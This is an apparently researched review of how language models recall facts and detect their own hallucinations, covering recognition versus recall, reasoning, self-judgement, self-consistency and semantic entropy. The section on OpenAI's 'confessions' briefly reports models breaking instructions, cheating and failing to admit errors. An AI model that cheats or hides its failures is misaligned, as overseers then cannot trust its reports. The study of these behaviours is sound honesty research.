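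Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues took rare facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and popular facts from the most-visited fifth. GPT-5 had encoded 91% of the rare facts and 98% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 53% of the rare ones and 78% of the popular ones without reasoning. A checker therefore still has stored knowledge to draw on. But even the rare facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training. GPT-5 would surely have encoded a much smaller share of lottery draws.

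### Reversed questions

A model may correctly state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to answer which band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. Many took it to mean that models store a link from Oasis to the Boardwalk but none in the other direction.

WikiProfile has a four-option multiple-choice version of every question, so it can show whether models recognise the answers to reversed questions. A direct question follows the order of the article, and a reversed one asks for whatever came first. The table covers only facts the model had encoded, and the models gave all answers without reasoning.

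| Model and direction | Recall | Recognition (multiple choice) | Recognition, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 83.0% | 86.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, reversed | 74.0% | 90.7% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, direct | 86.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reversed | 81.2% | 95.1% | 93.5% |

GPT-5's recall was 9 points worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but its recognition was almost 5 points better. Nine of the 13 models recognised the answers to reversed questions more often than those to direct ones.

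The right correction for guessing depends on how the model guesses. The researchers shuffled the options so that the correct one appeared in each position twice in eight attempts. A model that always chose the first option would therefore be right only twice and fail. A model that chose at random would get more than half of the attempts right only about 3% of the time, and it would have to do so for both wordings of the question to pass, so neither way of guessing has much effect on the scores.

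A model might also stick with whichever option seems most plausible. With four equally plausible options, it would be right a quarter of the time. The last column corrects for this by subtracting 25 percentage points from the score and dividing by 0.75. After this correction, the small advantage of GPT-5's recognition over its recall disappears on direct questions, but recognition is still 13.6 points ahead on reversed questions.

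Partial knowledge can make guessing even easier. The options for Love and Money's bassist include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, and a model that remembers both from Friends Again can rule them out without knowing the bassist. If models could always eliminate two options, a consistent guess would be right half the time. GPT-5's corrected recognition on reversed questions would then be 81.4%, still 7 points above its recall, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

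In a summary of *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall and that models have the knowledge in both directions. The first conclusion fits the results well, but the second doesn't follow from them. When a model sees "Love and Money" among the options, it can recall the band's bassist and compare him with the Bobby Paterson in the question. That requires only the link from the band to the bassist, which the model couldn't start from in the open question because the band wasn't named.

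This also suggests how a checker could use knowledge that the model stores but fails to recall. It could take the proposed band, ask the model for its bassist, and see whether the name matches. The check works just as well on a band the model itself proposed, but it can only improve the answer if the model sometimes proposes the right band.

### Does reasoning help recall?

The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning. In the WikiProfile study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but could not recall directly. It raised the share of all facts that GPT-5 could recall from 62% to 84%. Reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that models had not encoded, so it apparently helped mainly by giving access to stored facts. It also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions, compared with 12 on direct ones.

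Davidson and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort had almost no effect on recall. GPT 5.4 stayed at 45%, and none of the other five models changed by more than about a percentage point.

The most important difference is that Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues compared low effort with medium effort. If most of the benefit comes from the first stretch of reasoning, the second study would not have measured it, because its models were already reasoning at the low setting. In line with this, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the words "think step-by-step" raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, which already reasons, by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of closed-book questions.

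In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with questions that need no intermediate steps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model apparently used the longer text for extra computation. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to a length of about 2,000 tokens and declined from about 4,000. A similar limit could explain why medium effort was no better than low effort, although Gekhman and colleagues tested filler text on a different model.

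The content of the reasoning matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model only the related facts from its earlier reasoning, without the statement that answered the question, and it again named Birendra. Across both sets of questions, such lists of facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. This points to another difference between the studies, since a Wikipedia fact usually has many related facts that might bring it to mind, while a lottery draw has hardly any.

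The scoring may also have magnified the effect in the WikiProfile study, where a fact counts as known only if the model answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time. If reasoning raises the success rate on the hardest question from 45% to 55%, the fact can go from unknown to known. In an average over single answers, the same improvement adds 10 percentage points to that question's score.

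More reasoning changed recognition but did not always improve it. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of true answers, up from 82%, but rejected 61% of false ones, down from 64%. In GPT 5.4 mini, acceptance of true answers rose from 71% to 91%, while rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%. The extra reasoning mostly made these two models more likely to accept an answer, whether true or false. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead accepted fewer answers of both kinds.

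Reasoning can also help a checker by giving it better candidate answers. Gekhman and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised this number for all three models they tested, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

A model may invent facts while it reasons. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions cause some of this difference, because they lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose reasoning stated facts and got them all right would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the researchers found those attempts using a checker with web search, so this gain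 depended on information from outside the model.

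## Asking a model to judge its own answers

The simplest way to check a model's answer without searching is to ask the same model whether it is true. Models catch some of their factual errors this way, so they are slightly better at detecting errors than at avoiding them. But they approve most of their errors, and they can correct fewer than half of those they catch. In one experiment, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own mistakes, but it could find most of them by calculating or rereading the prompt.

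### True or false?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a procedure that researchers still use:

1. The model answers a question, for example with "Almaty".
2. A new prompt repeats the question, gives "Almaty" as the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to "(A)", which they call P(True).

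In tests on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the model rank right answers above wrong ones.

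Models of every size judged answers more accurately when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the line between what it accepts and rejects, or that it may be overconfident about them. Showing a model five of its own answers before it judged one of them improved its judgments of short answers, probably because agreement among the five is a clue to whether an answer is correct.

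The same researchers trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would usually answer correctly. It achieved an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. The model had no answer to inspect, so it could only be judging how hard the question was. A good P(True) score may also come largely from noticing hard questions, which only helps a model decide when to abstain.

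### How many of its own errors a model catches

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested this directly in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), using Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions briefly, without reasoning, and stated its confidence. It then saw each question again with its own answer and replied "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct. It got 75.5% of the questions right, and it accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers, that means it accepted about 740 right ones and 167 wrong ones.

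| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |

A rejection is a useful warning, because 84% of the rejected answers were wrong. About 82% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 75.5% of all answers, so an acceptance is much less informative. Gemma's balanced accuracy as a checker was 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

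A lenient checker like this can still be useful. If Claude Fable 5.2 judged its answers on AA-Omniscience at Gemma's rates, it would keep 774 of its 790 right answers and 82 of its 120 wrong ones, and its net score would rise from 67 to 69. The stricter hypothetical checker in the first section lowered the score to 61 because it discarded so many right answers. But Fable 5.2 already declines some questions, so its remaining errors may be harder for it to catch than Gemma's were for Gemma.

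Gemma's stated confidence in its answers separated right from wrong no better than the probabilities it had assigned to them when generating them (AUROC 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for the probabilities). But among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones Gemma would later reject (AUROC 0.74), while the probabilities did no better than chance (0.48).

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model checking its own answer draws on something other than the signal that produced it. They argue that a model relying on that signal alone could never decide it was wrong, because its answer is by definition the one it favoured most. That goes too far, because a model could reject its favoured answer if the probability was only 30%, which makes the answer more likely wrong than right. Their conclusion is better supported by the finding that the probabilities did not predict Gemma's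 rejections.

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers written by GPT-4o than at rejecting its own. The researchers showed it GPT-4o's wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and the detection scores they report imply that Gemma accepted only about 31% of the most plausible ones. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4o's wrong answers also covered questions Gemma could answer, while Gemma's own errors were all on questions it got wrong.

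Models also tend to accept answers on tasks other than trivia. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones. It covers multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems, where models also overlooked small errors in nearly correct solutions.

More capable models are not necessarily better at judging their own answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models trained further after pretraining. The more accurate a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept its own wrong solutions. The tests ranged from sudoku and mathematics to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, so they did not measure open recall of facts. One likely reason for the higher acceptance rate is that better models make fewer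 obvious errors. *Variation in Verification*, which tested 15 models on 12 benchmarks, found that errors from weak models are easier to detect than errors from strong ones.

### Correcting an error is harder than detecting it

In the last stage of the Gemma experiment, the model received its earlier answer and its verdict on that answer, then answered the question again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about a third of the new answers were correct. It therefore corrected about 25 of the 78 errors it detected per 1,000 questions.

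We would expect this if a model can detect that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. Gemma's stated confidence and the strength of its verdict were also barely better than chance at predicting which of its corrections would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53. When Gemma withdraws an answer, a user has reason to doubt the original but little reason to trust the replacement.

Even the gain of 3.7 points may not come from checking. Kumaran and colleagues forbade reasoning in the first answer but not in the second, and the second answers often included it. Reasoning can improve recall on its own, as the WikiProfile results in the previous section show. Gemma also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just accepted, and these made up more than a third of the wrong answers it changed. A fairer comparison would let the model reason in both answers and ask for a verdict in only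 one condition.

### Why checking barely helped on Natural Questions

Song and colleagues found even less improvement on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They tested Qwen-2 *base models*, which have had only pretraining, on 3,610 questions. Each model answered every question 128 times and checked each answer once. Each answer's score was the probability the model gave to the label "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". They then filtered the answers by score, using either a cut-off relative to the other scores or a fixed cut-off of 0.8.

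| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before filtering | Change, relative cut-off | Change, fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87% | +0.04 points | +0.02 points |
| 7 billion | 29.09% | +0.79 points | −0.05 points |
| 72 billion | 41.45% | +0.28 points | −0.05 points |

This seems to conflict with the Gemma result, where accuracy was about 6 points higher among accepted answers than among all answers. But Gemma's filter could drop a question altogether, while Song and colleagues measured whether filtering improved the mix of answers to each question. If a model can only tell which questions are hard, filtering would improve the first measure but not the second.

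Song and colleagues suspected before the test that checking would add little, because a model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact. Three other explanations are possible.

The checking prompt was weak. The models gave a one-word verdict, which was less reliable in the same researchers' mathematics tests than writing out their reasoning first. But Qwen-2 models still gained 2.4 to 5.3 points on mathematics with one-word verdicts, so the method can work with these models when there are errors they can detect.

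**Base models are poor judges.** They have not been trained to follow instructions, which might make them worse at checking. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both base models and instruction-trained models. Each of 14 models answered TriviaQA questions several times and then chose the best of its own answers. The researchers compared this choice with one picked at random.

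GPT-4-turbo improved only from 79.9% to 80.1%. The base version of LLaMA-2 70B gained the most, 3.2 points, while the chat version lost 1.6. The 14 models lost 1 point on average, but only because one small model, LLaMA-2 7B, fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The other 13 gained 0.2 points on average. The true gains may be slightly larger, because an unreadable choice was scored as the worst candidate, but usually less than 5% of choices were unreadable.

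Jiang and colleagues also tried to improve the judging by putting more examples in the prompt or using examples that explained the choice, but the LLaMA-2 chat models still did at most 0.2 points better than a random pick. When they replaced the wrong answers with correct answers to *other* questions, the models beat random picking by a wide margin. The models could therefore do the task, but their own wrong answers were too plausible for them to tell apart from correct ones.

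Two models gained more, Flan-T5-XXL (5.8 points) and Flan-UL2 (4.2 points). Their pretraining included filling gaps in text, whereas the other models learned by predicting the next token. Gap-filling may make a model relatively better at judging, but the training data also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models already knew these facts too well for checking to help. That can't be true of all the facts, because even the largest Qwen-2 model gave a wrong answer more than half the time. The gap would also be near zero if the models knew most of the facts either very well or not at all, since the few in between would hardly change the average. Testing this would require sorting the questions by how often each fact appears in the training data.

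The evidence suggests that neither the prompt nor the lack of further training is a full explanation. It doesn't yet distinguish between Song and colleagues' explanation and Davidson and colleagues', but according to both, the model has little knowledge that its answers did not already use.

### Errors that grow from an early "yes"

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports much more hopeful results. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions. When a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify its answer with a false claim. The researchers then asked the same model about that claim alone in a new session. On average, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

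One question was whether any US senator had both represented New Hampshire and studied at the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale. But when asked separately whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, it said no and correctly named Bowdoin College.

The error begins with the first word. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT about 98%, so they answered a hard question before writing out any of the steps. Each new word depends on the text so far, and after "Yes" the most natural continuation is the name of a senator, so the model gives one whether or not a suitable senator exists. Zhang and colleagues call this *hallucination snowballing*.

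A new session helps because it doesn't contain the earlier "Yes" for the model to justify. The separate question is also easier because the model only has to recall where Hale studied, with his name given as a cue, instead of searching through many people for a senator who meets two conditions.

The three sets of 500 questions required very different kinds of checking.

| Question | What the model needs to check its claim | Caught by ChatGPT | Caught by GPT-4 |
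|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a route between two cities, given a list of flights? | Rereading the list in the prompt | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |
| Is this number prime? | Dividing it by the proposed factors | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Did any senator represent this state and attend this college? | Recalling facts about the named senator | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |

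Only the senator questions test factual memory, and GPT-4 did worst on them. The paper gives ChatGPT 68.6% on these questions, but 98 of 153 is 64%. Using 64% lowers ChatGPT's overall average from 67% to about 66%.

Even 74% is hard to interpret, because all the claims that the models checked were false. A model that answered "No" to everything would have caught every error, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the models would reject true claims. The models also had two chances to catch each wrong senator, since they answered one question about the state and another about the college. Answering both at random would produce at least one "No" 75% of the time. The score alone therefore can't rule out guessing, though GPT-4 was probably not guessing, since it could name Hale's real college.

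These results also don't contradict those on Natural Questions, because a short answer to a single factual question has no false justification to examine. Asking again without the earlier text removes errors which that text caused, but it doesn't change what the model has stored.

The experiment is also from 2023, and models that reason before answering no longer have to start with "Yes" or "No". Even then, adding "Let's think step by step" eliminated all of both models' errors on the senator questions. But the correct answer was always "No", so excessive caution would also have eliminated them.

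Many newer models also check themselves without being told to. Lu and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own solutions, perhaps because they had already done most of the checking while solving the problems.

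In longer texts, a checker has to find a doubtful claim before it can ask about it. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well models could find altered words in Japanese newspaper articles without outside sources. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of only 52%, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

### Training a model to admit its errors

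Companies can also train models to report their own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a *confession*, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists what the answer should have achieved, judges whether it did, and names any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure never lowers the reward for the answer.

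Most of OpenAI's tests concerned broken instructions, cheating and similar behaviour, but five concerned hallucination. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the average results:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model flagged 93% of its hallucinations, far more than the 32% of errors that Gemma rejected. It also wrongly flagged 21% of the answers without a hallucination. Discarding every flagged answer would raise the share free of hallucinations from about 56% to 94%, but would also remove about a fifth of the good answers.

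The two experiments differ in more than the training. OpenAI's tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the model may often have known that it was making something up. Gemma answered ordinary trivia questions and had no reasoning to look back on. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a confessing model can draw on all the reasoning behind its answer, including what it never put into words. When they compared confessions before and after training, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed, where it had previously said that it was unsure.

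Confessions work less well for honest mistakes. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. A model can admit that "Almaty" was a guess, but it has nothing to admit if it firmly believes the answer. Barak and colleagues leave open whether a model reports more accurately on its own answers than on another model's, which would show how much access to its own reasoning helps.

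## Comparing repeated answers to the same question

The checks in the previous section rely on a model's opinion of its own answer. In a *self-consistency check*, somebody instead asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. When DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January as Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, anyone could see that at least two of the dates were wrong, because a person has only one birthday.

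Disagreement reveals errors because a model's answers vary when it is guessing. If a model has learned only that a birthday falls in autumn, its second guess will match its first about once in 91 tries, while a model that has learned the date will repeat it. Answers vary because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it follows its probabilities exactly.

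We learn much less from agreement between answers than from disagreement. If ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, we know that at most five are right, even without knowing the correct answer. If all ten agree, they are either all right or all wrong, and comparing them can't show which.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied this idea to whole passages. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, at temperature 0, and then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. The method scores each sentence of the original by how well the other versions support it.

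In the most accurate variant, a language model checks whether each version supports the sentence, one version at a time. "Yes" counts as 0 and "No" as 1, and the score is the average. If 18 of the 20 versions support a sentence about a person's birthplace, the sentence scores 0.1. This check doesn't require knowing where the person was born, because it only compares two texts.

The other four variants compare texts using similarity of wording, multiple-choice questions, word counts, or a small model trained to spot contradictions. The best word-counting method finds the sentence's rarest word across all versions, such as a city that appears only once. *SelfCheck-Eval* builds on this method by pooling the counts of words with nearly the same meaning.

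Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table shows how well some of the methods identified the sentences with errors and the accurate ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of selected sentences that are of the kind sought, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs.

| Method | Finding wrong sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
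|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83% | 54% |
| Rarest word | 86% | 58% |
| Contradiction model, 20 versions | 93% | 66% |
| Language model, 20 versions | 93% | 67% |
| Language model, Wikipedia text instead | 94% | 73% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the real article. This helped to find accurate sentences but hardly helped to find wrong ones. That is consistent with how the method works, since a false claim can also appear in every version.

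The test was easy in one respect, because GPT-3 had invented 32 of the passages from start to finish. When Manakul and colleagues left those out and looked only for major errors, the best variant scored 53%, against 30% for random selection. That variant also takes a lot of computation, since checking an average passage of eight sentences against 20 versions requires 160 comparisons. But four versions worked almost as well. The correlation between a passage's score and human judgment was 0.76 with four and 0.78 with 20.

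### Semantic entropy

Short answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Astana" and "It's Astana" are different strings of text, and a method that counts them as different answers will see uncertainty where there is none. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by measuring the spread of meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
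2. Put two answers in the same group if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the answers instead.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups.

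The table shows this calculation for four sets of ten answers about the capital of Kazakhstan. It uses shares and natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different cities | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Astana 5, Almaty 3, Karaganda 2 | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | 1.03 |
| Astana 10 | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| Almaty 10 | −1 ln 1 | 0 |

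The last two rows have the same score, although one set of answers is entirely right and the other entirely wrong. Swapping Astana and Almaty in the second row would not change its score either, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four factual datasets and one of mathematical word problems. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without grouping scored 0.69, as did a small classifier trained on the model's internal state.

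P(True), the self-judgement score from the previous section, reached 0.70. In this version, the prompt for the judgement included the model's sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. P(True) therefore drew on the same evidence of disagreement as the formula, but used it less effectively.

Biographies needed an extra step, because one version may describe a person's family and another their career. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers scored the claim by the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

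Farquhar and colleagues restrict their method to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model makes every time because it learned from false data. Their tests counted both kinds of error, so the method would probably score higher than 0.79 on confabulations alone.

### Better estimates and lower costs

Ten answers are a small sample. If a model gives a rival answer 10% of the time, that answer won't appear in any of the ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The usual calculation also underestimates entropy when there are many possible answers. The model that knows only the season has a true entropy of ln 91, or 4.5 nats, but an estimate from ten answers can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3.

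*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) corrects for this by estimating the total probability of the answers that the sample missed. This resembles Kalai and Vempala's estimate of the facts missing from training data. A version of the correction for language models came third in a comparison of error detectors. But a method that uses only group sizes cannot distinguish ten correct answers from ten identical wrong ones.

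*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes two other refinements that replace the strict grouping. Kernel Language Entropy allows for degrees of similarity between answers, and EigenScore measures how far apart the answers are when a model represents them as lists of numbers. The paper also describes methods that compare several answers as the state of the art on several benchmarks.

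Another problem is that models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even when they are uncertain. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes training them to give more diverse answers. More samples or a higher temperature can also help, but they make the check less stable and require more computation.

*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that sampling several answers typically takes five to ten times as much computation as giving one. Much of that computation is repeated. Answers to a question about Brazil's capital, for example, often begin "The capital of Brazil is", and the model recomputes those words each time. Gao and colleagues store the calculations for shared openings and reuse them. They also make the model's choice of words less random where the words carry little of the answer, so that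 more openings match. Together, these changes made sampling up to three times as fast without lowering the AUROC.

### When a model repeats its mistake

A *repeated error* is a wrong answer that a model gives in all or most samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well existing methods detect such errors. For every question a model got wrong at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as repeated ("self-consistent" in the paper's terms) if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and as varying otherwise.

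They then tested each detector on repeated and varying errors separately, with equal numbers of errors and of correct answers in both tests. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.93 | 0.79 |
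| Probes on the model and a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy was almost the best single-model method on varying errors and the worst on repeated ones, where it did little better than chance. Across four models and two datasets, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones.

Scores below 0.5 mean that the average repeated error looked safer than the average correct answer. For example, suppose every repeated error and 90% of correct answers have an entropy of zero, while the other 10% of correct answers have higher entropy. If we pair a random error with a random correct answer, they tie 90% of the time, and the correct answer looks more suspect 10% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.45.

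P(True) did better on repeated errors, perhaps because the model can use stored knowledge that never appeared in the answers when it gives a verdict. But like every other method in the table, it still did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones.

Tan and colleagues also counted the errors of nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, five from the Qwen2.5 family and four from Llama 3. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. For example, if a small model made 300 varying and 50 repeated errors, and a large one made 100 and 50, comparing answers could expose at most 86% of the small model's errors and 67% of the large one's. The method may therefore miss a growing share of errors as models improve, although the study did not include the leading commercial models.

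The number of repeated errors also depends on the temperature. Suppose two answers differ in a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives the wrong one 80% of the time. It would give that answer 15 times in a row 3.5% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes likely tokens more likely, so the model would give the wrong answer 94% of the time, and 15 times in a row 40% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as repeated might therefore have varied at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

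### Repeated errors and a second model

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. This improved detection of repeated errors for all four models on both datasets.

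They compared four choices of second model on the same set of errors, which Qwen2.5-7B had made repeatedly on science questions. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 0.825. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 0.836 if that model was from the same family and to 0.845 if it was a Llama model. Adding a probe on Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gave the Qwen2.5-7B probe no weight.

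A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. This may be partly because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and can answer more of the questions correctly. The 9.6% overlap could still be far higher than chance, since two models that erred independently would rarely give the same wrong name.

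### A circular test

Tan and colleagues sorted errors by whether the answers agreed and then tested a detector that looks for disagreement, so some of the difference they found was inevitable. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of such a gap remains without this circularity.

Researchers asked four models questions from three factual datasets, three times each, and counted a question as an error if none of the answers contained the right one. They called the error a "Ghost" (a repeated error) if at least two of the three answers matched, and "Flickering" if all three differed. For example, when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model said baseball all three times, but he plays football. When asked who composed *The Mission*, the same model answered "various", James Horner and The Doors. The correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

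A detector based on disagreement had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96 on errors that varied between answers and 0.34 to 0.55 on errors that repeated. The researchers treat this gap of 0.35 to 0.46 as only descriptive, because the measure they used to sort the errors was almost perfectly correlated with the one they used to detect them.

They therefore kept the sorting but changed the detector. When they compared the wording of the full responses instead of the extracted answers, the gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29. When they compared meaning, the gap was 0.08 to 0.26. The gap stayed positive for every model and dataset.

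These detectors still relied on the same answers used to sort the errors. In a stricter test, Darshan and colleagues had a single model answer each of 50 questions per dataset 18 times, then used nine answers to sort the errors and scored the other nine. The gap remained on two datasets but nearly disappeared on PopQA, where it was only 0.02 for the comparison of meaning. Even this test isn't fully independent, because both sets of answers reflect the model's tendency to vary or repeat itself.

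Two of the four models, LLaDA and Dream, are *diffusion* language models, which fill in a masked text over many steps, so a detector can examine how a single answer took shape instead of comparing several answers. Repeated errors were again harder to detect, but detection was still better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79. The gap was about 0.1 for LLaDA. For Dream, it was statistically significant on only one of the three datasets.

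So repeated errors seem harder to detect in general, but by much less than the raw gap suggests. The raw gap is still the relevant figure for someone who relies on comparing answers, because it shows what the comparison will miss.

Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated the same error while Dream's errors varied. For example, when asked for Dickens's unfinished last novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA gave *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

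The share of repeated errors is less certain. It was 59–77% for three of the models and 16–30% for Dream. But when the researchers grouped answers by two-way entailment, as semantic entropy does, Qwen2.5 7B's share on TriviaQA dropped from 77% to 42%. The count also includes some refusals. For example, Llama 3.1 8B said three times that it could not determine which cathedral a question meant, and this was counted as a repeated error.

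### Does reasoning make errors repeat?

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. Each model answered every problem eight times in both modes. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen *wrong* answers to the same problem match. If a model gives four wrong answers and three are the same, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.

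| Benchmark | Type of question | 8B model, reasoning off → on | 32B model, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | Mathematics | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | Mathematics | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science, four options | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects, ten options | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

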